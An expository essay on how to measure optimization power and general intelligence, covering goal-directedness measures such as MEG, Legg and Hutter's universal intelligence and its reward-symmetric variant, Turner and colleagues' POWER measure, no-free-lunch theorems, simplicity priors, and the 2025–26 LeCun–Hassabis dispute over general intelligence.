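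Suppose an agent keeps a room at 20 degrees, only one in 2³⁰ random policies does as well, and a 12-bit program can state that goal. The agent has 30 bits of success, and subtracting the program's length leaves 18. The observer then tries a goal that rewards the agent for doing exactly what it did. Only one random policy in 2³⁸ matches the behavior exactly, so the success rises to 38 bits. But the program for this goal has to list the behavior, which takes 40 bits, so the result is −2. The agent's score is therefore at least 18, and the second goal doesn't change it.

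Subtracting the length of the goal works only with a suitable choice of random policies. If random policies flip a coin at each of 1,000 junctions, only one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ turns left every time. The goal of turning left takes perhaps 15 bits to state, so an agent that always turns left scores about 985 bits despite its simple behavior. Kosoy suggests giving simple policies more weight, so that a policy whose shortest program has n bits gets a weight of about 2⁻ⁿ. "Always turn left" takes about as many bits to specify as a policy as it does as a goal, so the score falls to around zero. Under this version, a high score requires behavior that is much harder to specify than the goal it serves.

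That creates a problem for some powerful agents. An agent that tries every possible plan and picks the best one for its goal may be extremely powerful, but its program is short, containing just the goal, a model of the environment and a few lines of code for exhaustive search. After the deduction for the goal, little is left. One of Kosoy's versions therefore counts computing time and memory as well as program length, both for running the policy and for preparing it beforehand, and weights each of them. An exhaustive search then has a high total even though its code is short. Kosoy later concluded that program length alone can work in an idealized setting, where the agent faces such a wide range of possible environments that no computable search could find the best policy.

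The full definition involves searching over the agent's possible beliefs as well as its possible goals. A man who carries an umbrella through the desert every day looks incompetent if the observer assumes he knows the climate, but sensible if the observer assumes he expects rain and wants to stay dry. The measure penalizes beliefs more the further they are from a standard starting point, because otherwise the observer could excuse any behavior by inventing a strange belief.

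The measure thus addresses Armstrong and Mindermann's argument by building in the kind of assumptions they said an observer would need. It treats every agent as a maximizer of something, so it describes the minimizer that dislikes left as a maximizer that likes left. It also relies on short goals being more plausible than long ones. A goal's length depends on the language its program is written in. Changing the language shifts the length by at most a constant, but that constant could easily exceed 18 bits.

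Subtracting the length of the goal's description also makes the measure less neutral between goals. Take two agents that each achieve 30 bits of success, one on a goal that takes 12 bits to state and the other on a goal that takes 25. By Yudkowsky's measure they are equally powerful. Kosoy's measure gives the first agent at least 18 bits but may give the second only 5, if no shorter goal fits its behavior well. An observer who knows neither goal has reason to be more skeptical about the longer one, since longer goals give more room to fit the behavior by luck. But the resulting score depends on how easy the goal is to describe as well as how well the agent does, so it can fall when a new goal is just as hard to achieve but takes longer to state.

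Nobody can apply the definition directly to a real system, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general.

### Measuring how well a goal predicts behavior

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a measure that a computer can calculate, at least in small environments. MEG builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps predict what it does. It compares predictions based on a goal with predictions based on pure chance.

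A goal alone does not predict how competently an agent will pursue it. For each level of expected utility that an agent could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the most random policy that achieves exactly that level. In the standard setting of reinforcement learning, these policies differ only in a number β, the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the policy acts at random. As β grows it chooses better actions more and more often, and when β is negative it favors worse ones. The goal-directedness of a policy π toward a utility function U is

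MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[ Σ ( log π_β(action) − log(1 / number of available actions) ) ]

where π_β is the policy with rationality β, the sum runs over the agent's decisions, and E_π is the average over what the agent really does. The formula finds the level of competence that best predicts the agent and measures how much better those predictions are than random guesses.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and walks toward it 80% of the time. The best prediction also gives an 80% chance of walking toward the cheese. That prediction has an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, so the mouse's goal-directedness is 0.19, or about 0.28 bits with logarithms to base 2, as in Yudkowsky's measure. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, or 1 bit, and so would a mouse that always avoided it. They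 score the same because MEG measures how unlikely it is that the agent's performance is an accident, and consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success. MEG therefore avoids the sign problem by ignoring whether the agent does better or worse than chance. MacDermott and colleagues note that anyone who objects could give a negative score to policies that do worse than chance.

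When the goal is unknown, the observer specifies a set of possible utility functions and takes the highest score:

MEG(π) = max over U in the set of MEG_U(π)

The observer can also name some variables, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, and allow every utility function that depends only on them. Rescaling a utility function doesn't change the score, so this leaves three possibilities for the cheese: the mouse wants it, wants to avoid it, or doesn't care.

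MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid where an agent tries to get from the top left corner to the top right while wind sometimes pushes it toward a cliff along the top edge. The agent gets 10 points in the goal square, loses 10 on a cliff square and loses 1 anywhere else. For the unknown goal, they trained a small neural network to find the utility function over squares that best predicted the agent's behavior. In one experiment, they made more and more of the agent's moves random. Its goal-directedness toward the real reward fell toward zero, and so did its score with an unknown goal, because nearly random behavior doesn't suit any goal over squares.

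A second experiment shows more clearly what happens when the observer has to find the goal. The researchers enlarged the goal region from one square to as many as four, and each time measured an agent that was optimal for the new reward. Goal-directedness toward the real reward fell as the goal became easier, because more policies did well on it and success was weaker evidence of deliberate optimization. The score with an unknown goal stayed high because a narrower goal predicted the agent's movements better than the real reward did. The agent went to the nearest goal squares, so its behavior also fit a goal that rewarded only those squares.

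The search worked as intended and found the goal that made the agent's behavior look most deliberate, but it did not measure how well the agent pursued its actual goal. An agent that wants to reach any of several places but favors one route will look as if it strongly wants to reach one particular place. This doesn't matter if the observer only wants to know whether the system is steering, but it is a serious problem for comparing how much optimization power the system has for different goals, because the observer may be scoring a goal that nobody gave the system.

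A theorem in the same paper generalizes the difficulty. If an agent's decisions affect some distant result only through a set of intermediate events, the agent is at least as goal-directed toward the intermediate events as toward the result. An observer trying to detect optimization therefore doesn't have to follow the consequences indefinitely into the future. But for the same reason, the observer can't tell from a high score whether the agent ultimately wants something or only needs it along the way.

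MacDermott and colleagues mention penalizing complex goals as an alternative, but they rely instead on the observer's choice of variables, and the score can depend entirely on that choice. Suppose a mouse always turns left, wherever the cheese is. If the observer allows only goals about cheese, the mouse scores zero, because it gets the cheese half the time and no such goal predicts its turns better than chance. If the observer allows goals about where the mouse ends up, it scores the maximum of 1 bit. Whether the mouse counts as preferring the left side or as a mere device therefore depends on what the observer assumes a mouse could care about.

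If the observer allows goals that depend on the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because one such goal rewards the agent for following that policy. MacDermott and colleagues point out that, for this reason, measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it produces would tell us little. They also warn that an agent can get a misleadingly low score if it works hard toward something the observer didn't think to include. They describe the score as a measure of the evidence that certain variables provide, so a low score doesn't show that the agent has no goal.

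MEG does not measure general ability, even with a well-chosen set of variables. A mouse that has memorized the single best route through one maze scores as high in that maze as a mouse that could find its way through any maze. The score covers only the situations the agent encounters, so two almost identical policies can score very differently if their first moves lead to different parts of the environment. Calculating MEG also requires the observer to try out other policies in the environment, which makes it unsuitable for someone who can only watch. The calculation may also be impractical in large environments.

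The choice of variables matters most for systems that people can redirect. Suppose a mouse hears the word "left" or "right", each half the time, and always goes where it is told. The mouse scores zero if the observer considers only goals about its location, because it ends up on each side equally often, but it gets the maximum score if the goals can also depend on the word. MacDermott and colleagues likewise note that the goal-directedness of agents that take instructions is fully visible only when the instruction is one of the variables. An observer who doesn't know about the instructions could conclude that a perfectly obedient system has no goals.

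## What does averaging performance over many goals measure?

An observer can give a system many goals in turn and average the results. The observer then knows what counts as success each time and does not have to infer both the system's goal and its ability from its behavior. The best-known measure of this kind comes from Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They surveyed definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

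An agent has to find out what its goal is before it can pursue it. Legg and Hutter convey the goal through rewards, as people do with animals. At each step the agent receives a reward along with its other observations, and it has to learn what earns more. They decided against building the goal in, because each agent would then have only one, and against explaining it in words, because many agents have no language. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar for each correct guess. Paying for wrong guesses instead would give the player a new goal without changing the coins or the possible guesses.

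### Universal intelligence

In this framework an agent π takes the whole history of observations, rewards and actions so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. An environment μ takes the same history and gives a probability for each possible next observation and reward. The universal intelligence of π is

Υ(π) = Σ over μ in E of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

E is the set of all environments that a computer program can simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is π's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine the score, according to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019). K depends on the reference machine, which is in effect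 the programming language. Because K is uncomputable, nobody can calculate the score exactly.

The formula has no separate symbol for the goal, which enters only through the rewards in μ, so the sum varies the goal together with everything else about the environment. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess, which has a small weight. Legg and Hutter rank it below an agent that just keeps a table of which action has paid best after each observation. They also remark that if someone changed the rules of chess, Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it, while Garry Kasparov, the world champion it played, would still be a formidable player. This inability to handle new rules is different from an inability to pursue new goals, but both lower the score.

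The weights also depend on each environment's complexity rather than its difficulty. Legg and Hutter describe a complex environment whose observations may be impossible to predict, but which gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. They chose complexity to favor agents that prefer simple explanations of what they observe.

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, turned the definition into a practical test. They generated random programs in a very small programming language, treated each program as an environment, and averaged the rewards an agent earned, using 10,000 samples for most agents. Random generation produces short programs more often than long ones, so the sample roughly reproduces the weights without the need to calculate K. The simplest learning agent tracked only the average reward for each action. The most advanced, MC-AIXI,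 built a predictive model and planned with it. In trials of 100,000 steps, the agents ranked in the expected order, with MC-AIXI first. In shorter trials, all the learning agents scored lower and MC-AIXI no longer ranked first, apparently because its complex world model takes longer to learn.

The test did respond to planning ability, since MC-AIXI's score rose consistently when it simulated more possible futures before each move. But the effect of trial length points to a difficulty that Legg and Hutter mention in testing animals. A test that rewards an animal for success measures both whether it can learn what the task is and whether it can solve it, so a low score may reflect a failure at either.

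### Reversing the rewards

Legg and Hutter allowed only rewards between 0 and 1. Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, extend the range to −1, so that environments can punish agents as well as reward them. They then define a dual for every environment and every agent. The dual environment μ̄ responds to actions as μ does, except that it reverses the sign of every reward. The dual agent π̄ acts as π would if every past reward had the opposite sign:

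π̄(action | history) = π(action | history with every reward reversed)

The dual agent thus uses all of the original's skill to collect punishments. Alexander and Hutter prove that its score is the negative of the original's.

The proof begins by putting the dual agent in the dual environment. The environment reverses each reward, and the agent in effect reverses it back, so the agent takes the same actions with the same probabilities as the original agent in the original environment. Only the sign of the total differs:

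V(π̄, μ̄) = −V(π, μ)

Reversing the rewards twice restores the original environment, so we can swap μ and μ̄ in this equation:

V(π̄, μ) = −V(π, μ̄)

The set of environments contains the dual of each of its members. If an environment and its dual also have the same complexity, they have the same weight, and adding up all the environments gives

Υ(π̄) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π̄, μ) = −Σ 2^(−K(μ̄)) V(π, μ̄) = −Υ(π)

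The last step works because a sum over all the duals covers the same environments as a sum over all the originals.

Some reference machines assign different complexities to an environment and its dual, which is the same environment with the rewards reversed. With a suitable encoding, Alexander and Hutter can modify any reference machine to make the two complexities equal. Every program in the modified language starts with one of two keywords. One runs the program as usual and the other reverses its rewards, so neither version of an environment needs a longer program.

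As a corollary, an agent that ignores rewards scores zero. Its actions may depend on everything else it observes but not on the rewards it has received, so reversing the rewards does not change its behavior. It is therefore its own dual, and its score must equal its own negative. Alexander and Hutter regard this as a good feature of symmetric machines. An agent that blindly repeats one action may collect a large reward by luck in some environment, but it has equally bad luck in the dual environment, and the two cancel. Legg and Veness had already built the same cancellation into their test. The first bit of each program determines whether its rewards are reversed, so agents that act randomly score zero.

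### A capable agent can score zero

Suppose an environment gives a reward of 1 for action *a* and −1 for action *b*, and its dual swaps the two rewards. Four agents each play 100 rounds in each environment without knowing which one they are in. The first seeks reward. It starts with *a*, repeats its action after a reward of 1, and switches after a reward of −1. The second avoids reward. It also starts with *a*, but switches after 1 and repeats after −1. The third always chooses *a*, and the fourth chooses at random. An agent's score in each environment is its total reward divided by 100, so it lies between −1 and 1.

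| Agent | Original | Dual | Average | Absolute value of average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows reward | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Flees reward | −0.98 | −1.00 | −0.99 | 0.99 |
| Always chooses *a* | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Chooses at random (expected) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent that follows reward averages slightly less than 1 because it needs one round in the dual to find out where it is. With more rounds, its average approaches 1, and the average of the agent that flees reward approaches −1.

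The corollary applies to sophisticated agents as well as simple ones. Few people would object to a zero for the agent that always chooses *a*, which might be just a lever stuck in one position. But suppose a chess program wins nearly every game and cannot respond to rewards. It scores almost 1 in an environment that rewards wins and punishes losses, and almost −1 in the dual, so it also averages zero. A program that moves at random against the same opponents scores almost −1 in the first environment and almost 1 in the dual, which again averages zero. By Yudkowsky's measure, with wins ranked above losses, the first program has far more optimization power than the second.

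The average therefore measures how well a system adopts the goals it is given and then achieves them, and a high score requires both. A system could score near zero because it achieves nothing or because it achieves a great deal for a goal of its own.

The score of exactly zero depends on the agent never responding to reward. Bostrom's planner, which wants only to count the grains of sand on an island, might work hard for a reward it could exchange for more time there, just as people would make paperclips for the aliens' money. But rewards in Legg and Hutter's framework can't be exchanged for anything, so the planner would have no reason to try to earn them. It might still use them as clues about its surroundings, in which case its score need not be exactly zero.

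The agent that flees reward, by contrast, has a score far from zero. Alexander and Hutter compare it to someone who gets every question on a true-false test wrong, which is as hard as getting every question right. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) also points out that scoring very low on Legg and Hutter's measure is as hard as scoring very high. One could therefore measure intelligence by the absolute value |Υ(π)|. Alexander and Hutter say this would fit Bostrom's orthogonality thesis better, since it would count an agent that wants punishment as intelligent. They don't choose between the two versions. In their view, the signed score measures performance, and the absolute value measures an agent's ability to push rewards consistently to one extreme or the other.

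Taking the absolute value turns the reward-fleeing agent's −0.99 into 0.99 but leaves the chess program's score at zero. The orthogonality thesis covers final goals unrelated to the reward signal, such as counting sand, so the absolute value accommodates only a small part of the goals it covers. Taking the absolute value in each environment before averaging would not work either. The chess program would then score almost 1, but so would the program that moves at random and nearly always loses, and the stuck lever would score exactly 1.

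The two agents also differ in whether reversing their reward signal would redirect them. Someone who knew that an agent fled reward could reverse its signal and benefit as much as from an agent that seeks reward. Alexander and Hutter note this possibility, but they also construct a symmetric machine for which no program can always tell whether an agent's score is positive or negative. Reversing the signal to the chess program would have no effect, because the program does not respond to it.

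An agent can respond to rewards and still score zero. Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*, study agents that do this because they are their own duals. Suppose an agent tosses a coin before each trial to decide whether to seek or avoid reward throughout that trial. It gets an extreme result every time, but reversing the rewards only swaps the roles of heads and tails, so its score is zero, and so is the absolute value. Alexander and colleagues prove that if a weighted average over environments gives zero to every agent that is its own dual, it must also give every agent and its dual opposite scores. This follows because the coin-tossing agent's score is the average of the scores for seeking and avoiding reward, and two numbers that average zero are opposites.

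Another theorem in the same paper helps explain why an agent gets no credit for pursuing a goal of its own. Suppose a lottery picks an environment at the start of each trial, using the weights as probabilities, and the agent isn't told which one it has entered. The agent's expected reward is then its weighted average over all the environments. Alexander and colleagues prove that a single environment can reproduce the results of this lottery for every agent, provided that the weights add up to 1 and that expected total rewards stay between −1 and 1 throughout. An average over many goals is therefore also a score for one goal, which is to find out what the current environment rewards and to provide it. The measurement still depends on that goal, which favors systems that take their goals from outside.

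### Changing only the goal

Universal intelligence averages over environments with different rules as well as different rewards. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, keep the rules fixed and average over reward functions alone. Theirs is the theorem about optimal agents that Thorstad criticizes, and it relies on a measure they call POWER:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[ V*_R(s) − R(s) ]

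R is a reward function that assigns a number to each state, and E is the average over some chosen distribution of such functions. V*_R(s) is the total reward the best policy for R would collect starting from state s. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the starting state, because the agent doesn't control where it starts. The factor in front keeps the result bounded as γ approaches 1.

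Suppose the reward for each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. An agent in a dead end collects the reward for that one state forever, so the dead end has a POWER of 1/2. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there, it can choose the state with the higher reward. The larger of two such numbers averages 2/3, which is the POWER of that position.

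POWER describes a position regardless of who occupies it, because V* assumes the best policy for each reward function, even if nobody could find that policy. A novice and a champion who take over the same chess position against the same opponent therefore have the same POWER. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that this can lead to strange conclusions. For example, anyone choosing a lottery ticket would count as able to win, because one of the available tickets is the winner.

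In an appendix, they adapt the measure to agents with limited knowledge. They describe the agent by a function, pol, that takes a reward function and a discount rate and returns roughly the best policy the agent knows for that goal. The new measure averages the rewards these policies earn instead of the rewards the best possible policies would earn.

Their example has five end states and 10^(10^10) possible actions. Three of the states are easy to find by acting at random, but each of the other two requires one particular action. An agent that knows nothing about the environment acts at random whatever the reward function, so with rewards between 0 and 1 as before, it averages 1/2. Once it knows how to reach the three easy states, it can pick the best of them, and its average rises to 3/4. If it knows how to reach all five, its average is 5/6. The starting position is the same throughout,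 so the increase comes entirely from what the agent knows.

This adaptation also separates achieving a goal from discovering it, because pol receives the whole reward function at the start. But it has the same problem with agents that have goals of their own. Suppose an agent knows how to reach all five end states but cares only about one of the two that are hard to find, so it always goes there. Its pol returns the same policy for every reward function, and the reward for any one state, averaged over those functions, is 1/2. The agent therefore scores the same as the one that knows nothing, even though it reliably reaches a state that random actions would almost never reach.

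Anyone applying the definition to a real system has to decide how to give the system each reward function. The score reflects run-time independence if the tester types an instruction, and retraining independence if the tester retrains the system for each goal. The single-minded agent might score 5/6 if retrained for each goal, provided that retraining changed its goal without damaging its knowledge. Two testers could therefore follow the definition correctly and report very different scores for the same system.

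An average can also hide large differences between goals. Suppose one system earns half of the best possible reward for every goal, while another earns all of it for half the goals and none for the others. Both average 50%, but only the first could be goal-neutral, so a tester has to look at each goal's result separately. Comparing each result with V* also does not make the goals equally difficult. In the example with five end states, two goals might each offer a reward of 1, one for reaching an easy state and the other for reaching a hard one. The best possible reward is the same for both, but an agent could reach the easy state by accident.

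## Is there a neutral way to choose which goals count?

An average over goals needs weights, and the weights alone can decide which of two systems ranks higher. If system A scores 1.0, 0.2 and 0.2 on three goals and system B scores 0.6 on each, B ranks higher when the goals are weighted equally, but A ranks higher when the first goal gets more than half the total weight.

| Weights on the three goals | Average for A | Average for B |
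|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.60 |

If the second and third goals share the remaining weight equally, A leads whenever the first goal gets more than half of the total.

Equal weights aren't neutral, because the result depends on how the tester counts goals. Suppose the tester splits the first goal, winning at chess, into four: winning as White, winning as Black, winning fast games and winning slow ones. If A scores 1.0 and B scores 0.6 on all four, A now leads by 0.73 to 0.60, although neither system has changed.

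Voting does not avoid the problem. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* considers an election in which each environment counts as a vote for the agent that earns more reward there. B would win the original example by two votes to one, but majority voting can also rank A above B, B above C and C above A. Arrow's impossibility theorem applies to consistent rules that meet two modest conditions: they respect unanimous votes, and they rank any two agents only by how voters compare those two. If the number of voters is finite, every such rule has a dictator, which here means a single environment whose result always decides the ranking. With infinitely many environments, rules without a dictator exist, but they depend on a free ultrafilter, a mathematical object that nobody can construct.

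### Counting every goal equally

A tester could try to avoid choosing by including every possible goal with the same weight. Wolpert and Macready's no-free-lunch theorem, published in 1997, implies that such an average can't distinguish one search algorithm from another. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state it for a finite set of points and a finite set of values. A goal is a function f that assigns a value to each point. An algorithm picks a point, learns its value, and uses everything it has learned so far to pick the next point, never trying the same one twice. Performance can be any number calculated from the values found, such as the best so far. For any two algorithms a and b, any number of steps m and any level of performance k,

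Σ over all f of P(performance = k | f, m, a) = Σ over all f of P(performance = k | f, m, b)

For example, a searcher might open four boxes one at a time, each containing either a prize or nothing. There are 16 ways to fill the boxes. Whatever the searcher finds in the first three, two fillings remain possible, one with a prize in the fourth box and one without. If all 16 fillings count equally, the opened boxes give no information about the next one, so no rule for choosing boxes does better on average than any other.

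The theorem also holds for some smaller sets of goals. Researchers before Igel and Toussaint had proved that it holds for a set of equally likely functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling the values of any function among the points produces another function in the set. The four fillings with exactly one prize form a closed set, and every searcher needs 2.5 openings on average to find the prize. If we add a filling with prizes in the first two boxes, the set is no longer closed because it lacks the other fillings with two prizes. A searcher who opens the boxes from first to last now needs 2.2 openings on average to find a prize, and one who goes from last to first needs 2.6.

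Igel and Toussaint's own result covers unequal probabilities. All algorithms perform equally well if and only if

p(f) = p(g) whenever g is a rearrangement of f

They argue that real problems are unlikely to meet this condition. By their formula, only 31 of the 65,535 non-empty sets of fillings for the four boxes are closed under permutation, and the share shrinks very quickly as the number of boxes grows. McDermott (2019), in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*, objects that nobody chooses problems by drawing a set at random, so the rarity of closed sets is little evidence about real problems.

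Igel and Toussaint have a better argument. In real problems, neighboring points often have similar values. Shuffling the temperatures on a weather map, for example, would put arctic cold next to tropical heat, so the set of realistic weather maps is not closed under shuffling. Some ways of searching for the warmest place therefore beat others.

Escaping the theorem does not tell anyone which algorithm to use. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, writes the probability that an algorithm reaches a given level of performance as a sum:

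P(performance = k | algorithm) = Σ over all f of P(f) × P(performance = k | f, algorithm)

The first factor describes which problems occur, and the second describes the algorithm. An algorithm performs well when the two match. Knowing that P(f) is not uniform doesn't help unless we also know which functions it favors. For some choices of P(f), a search that climbs toward high values when it should be looking for low ones would beat a sensible search.

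Yudkowsky's measure has a similar property. Take the 1,024 outcomes from the earlier example and every possible ordering of them without ties. Any particular outcome ranks first in 1/1,024 of the orderings, second in another 1/1,024, and so on. Its average score is therefore

(1/1,024) × Σ from r = 1 to 1,024 of log₂(1,024/r) ≈ 1.44 bits

A process that picks an outcome independently of the ordering scores about 1.44 bits on average, whether it produces a working car or a heap of scrap.

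An agent that knows the ordering and can bring about any of the outcomes scores 10 bits every time. The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't apply to such an agent, because it concerns black-box search, in which, as McDermott explains, the algorithm has only the values of the points it has tried and can't inspect the function itself. A chess planner told to lose can calculate which moves lead to defeat before it makes any. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a system must be bad at some goals to be good at others, if it is given the goal in a form it can reason about.

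However, nobody could tell an agent most of the goals in this average. A typical ordering of 1,024 outcomes takes about 8,800 bits to write down because it has no pattern that would allow a shorter description. If the outcomes differed in 300 yes-or-no features, there would be about 10⁹⁰ of them, and a list ranking them would have more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. The goals that people can state in a sentence are a tiny, highly structured fraction of all possible goals.

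### Weighting goals by simplicity

Legg and Hutter's measure favors structure by giving simpler environments more weight, but those weights depend on the reference machine. For prediction, this dependence does little harm. If a predictor favors short programs, changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of errors, however long the predictor runs. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that there is no such limit for agents.

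AIXI, the idealized agent in Armstrong's argument for orthogonality, gets the highest possible score when the measure uses the same reference machine as AIXI does. Suppose AIXI's first action is to press the left of two buttons. In one possible environment, pressing left brings a reward of 0 forever and pressing right brings a reward of 1 forever. If the measure instead uses a reference machine that gives this environment 99% of the total weight, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while an agent that presses right and does nothing afterward scores at least 0.99.

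Leike and Hutter also prove that any policy a computer can run, even doing nothing, scores as close to the maximum as one likes under some choice of machine. The proof uses what they call a dogmatic prior, which gives most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the chosen policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure. If following the policy has an expected future reward above some small number ε, the weights can be set so that departing from it has an expected reward below ε, which makes following the policy the best strategy. This works because only the environments that share the small remaining weight would give any reward after a departure.

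An agent that starts with these weights never discovers that the threat is empty, because while it obeys, the threatening environment produces the same observations as the normal one. Leike and Hutter give the example of a policy that predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior for this policy would get only a third of the bits right, fewer than if it guessed at random. A predictor avoids this problem because it sees the correct answer whatever it guessed, whereas an agent may never see what a different action would have led to.

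One could reply that nobody would choose such a machine without wanting this result. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but it is hard to say what would make a machine natural. One proposal is to require that the machine and some standard machine can each simulate the other with a short program. By Leike and Hutter's figures, a dogmatic machine with ε at one in a thousand needs only 10 extra bits to simulate the standard one. The number of extra bits the standard machine needs to simulate the dogmatic one grows with the complexity of the favored policy. The requirement could therefore exclude dogmas about complicated policies, but probably not a dogma about doing nothing. Applying it also means choosing a standard machine, which was the original problem.

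In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller looked for a natural choice of computer that needs no standard. He studied a process in which universal computers randomly emulate one another, because he expected unnatural computers to be hard to emulate. A stable distribution for this process would give every computer a weight that nobody had to choose, but Müller proved that none exists over all computers. His analysis of why suggests to him that every other attempt to remove the dependence on the choice of computer must fail too, though restricting the process to a smaller class of computers might reduce the dependence.

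These results don't make every choice of weights equally reasonable. A tester who gave 99% of the weight to a world that punishes pressing the left button would have no good reason for doing so. But justifying any other choice would require facts about the goals and environments that systems actually encounter.

### The structure of real problems

Some of those facts are available for supervised learning, where a system learns from labeled examples how to label new ones. This field's no-free-lunch theorem says that every learner gets 50% of unseen examples right, averaged over every possible way of assigning yes-or-no labels. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, point out that almost all of those labelings are patternless. At most one in 512 strings of a given length can be compressed by 10 bits or more. But when Goldblum and colleagues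 used trained neural networks to compress the labels of real datasets, they shortened most of the ones they tried by a large margin.

Goldblum and colleagues also tested whether a learner needs to suit one particular kind of data. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks, turned each row into an image with one pixel per column, and trained networks designed for photographs to predict the labels. Neighboring pixels in these images have no meaningful relation, which made much of the networks' design useless, but the networks still predicted well. The researchers attribute nearly all of this success to a preference for simple solutions.

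Language models showed the same preference. GPT-3, released in 2020, gave exponentially lower probability to number sequences that took longer formulas to generate. The older GPT-2 favored simple sequences even before training, when its internal settings were random. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems "should play no part" in discussions of how to build models.

Wolpert had already answered an earlier argument of this kind. He argued that work claiming to refute the theorems by appeal to simplicity merely assumes that simple hypotheses are more likely, and the theorems allow any such assumption. Goldblum and colleagues measured real datasets and found them compressible, so they do more than assume simplicity. But they explain that networks succeed because their biases match the world's regularities, and Wolpert's formula requires just such a match. The disagreement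 is mostly about whether the theorems have any practical use.

This evidence is about labels, which are facts about the world, and goals need not share their structure. The rules of chess are short, but someone could ask a program to reach any of a million positions that a computer had drawn at random. We can expect structure in the goals people set deliberately, because people usually have to describe them in words or as a short reward function. This reasoning may not apply to goals that a system acquires by accident in training.

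A goal with a short description may also be hard for a particular kind of system. Goldblum and colleagues note that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can't implement many short algorithms because they do a limited amount of computation for each input. Such goals would count heavily if goals were weighted by the length of their shortest program, but not if they were weighted by how naturally a transformer represents them.

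### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

In December 2025, two prominent AI researchers argued in public about whether general intelligence exists. Yann LeCun, who was then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, said on a podcast that the concept makes no sense because human intelligence is highly specialized. He gave the example of chess, where computers easily beat people because people lack the memory to explore enough continuations. He argued that people feel general only because they can't conceive of the problems they would fail at, and so are "general in all of the problems that we can imagine" (Fast Company, 2025).

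Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis accepted that the no-free-lunch theorem forces any practical system to specialize somewhat in the problems it learns from. But he argued that a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He said human brains and large AI models come close to this. He also thought it more remarkable that people invented chess than that they play it imperfectly.

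Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors responded in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that even if brains could learn anything given unlimited resources, real brains have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They say that Magnus Carlsen, often considered the best chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards.

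Much of this dispute is about which problems to count. If every computable problem counts equally, LeCun is right that people are narrow, but so is every other possible system. If learning time is unlimited, Hassabis is right that people are general, but his standard is very easy to meet, because a program that tried every possible solution in turn would eventually succeed at any problem where it could check the answer. Neither standard measures how much optimization power a system keeps when it has a new goal and limited time.

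Goldfeder and colleagues also use the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that specialists beat generalists. They reason that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. But the theorem doesn't imply that specialists win, because a specialist does no better, averaged over all possible functions, than a generalist or a random search. The energy argument works only if effort spent on one task does little for the others. That is true of patternless tasks, but the airline and advertising experiments suggest that many real tasks share structure. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning such tasks together can help, and warn that it can also hurt when tasks compete for a network's capacity. The theorem doesn't determine which effect is larger.

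### Choosing a limited set of goals

A more modest approach is to say in advance which goals count. The AI researcher François Chollet did this in a 2019 paper, quoted by Goldfeder and colleagues, that defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over "a scope of tasks", taking into account what it already knew, how much experience it had and how hard it was to generalize. He described human intelligence as general only "in a limited sense" and proposed comparing AI with it. Goldfeder and colleagues call this a contradiction in terms, but they object mainly to the word "general", and a measure can still have a clearly defined scope.

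Their own alternative also requires choosing which tasks count. They propose judging AI by how quickly it learns to outperform people at anything people can do, and to perform other tasks that "have utility". They don't define utility, but mention economic value and social agreement as possible definitions. These could give very different results. For example, a system that learned to design profitable advertisements but not to treat a rare disease might do well if utility meant economic value and badly if it meant social agreement.

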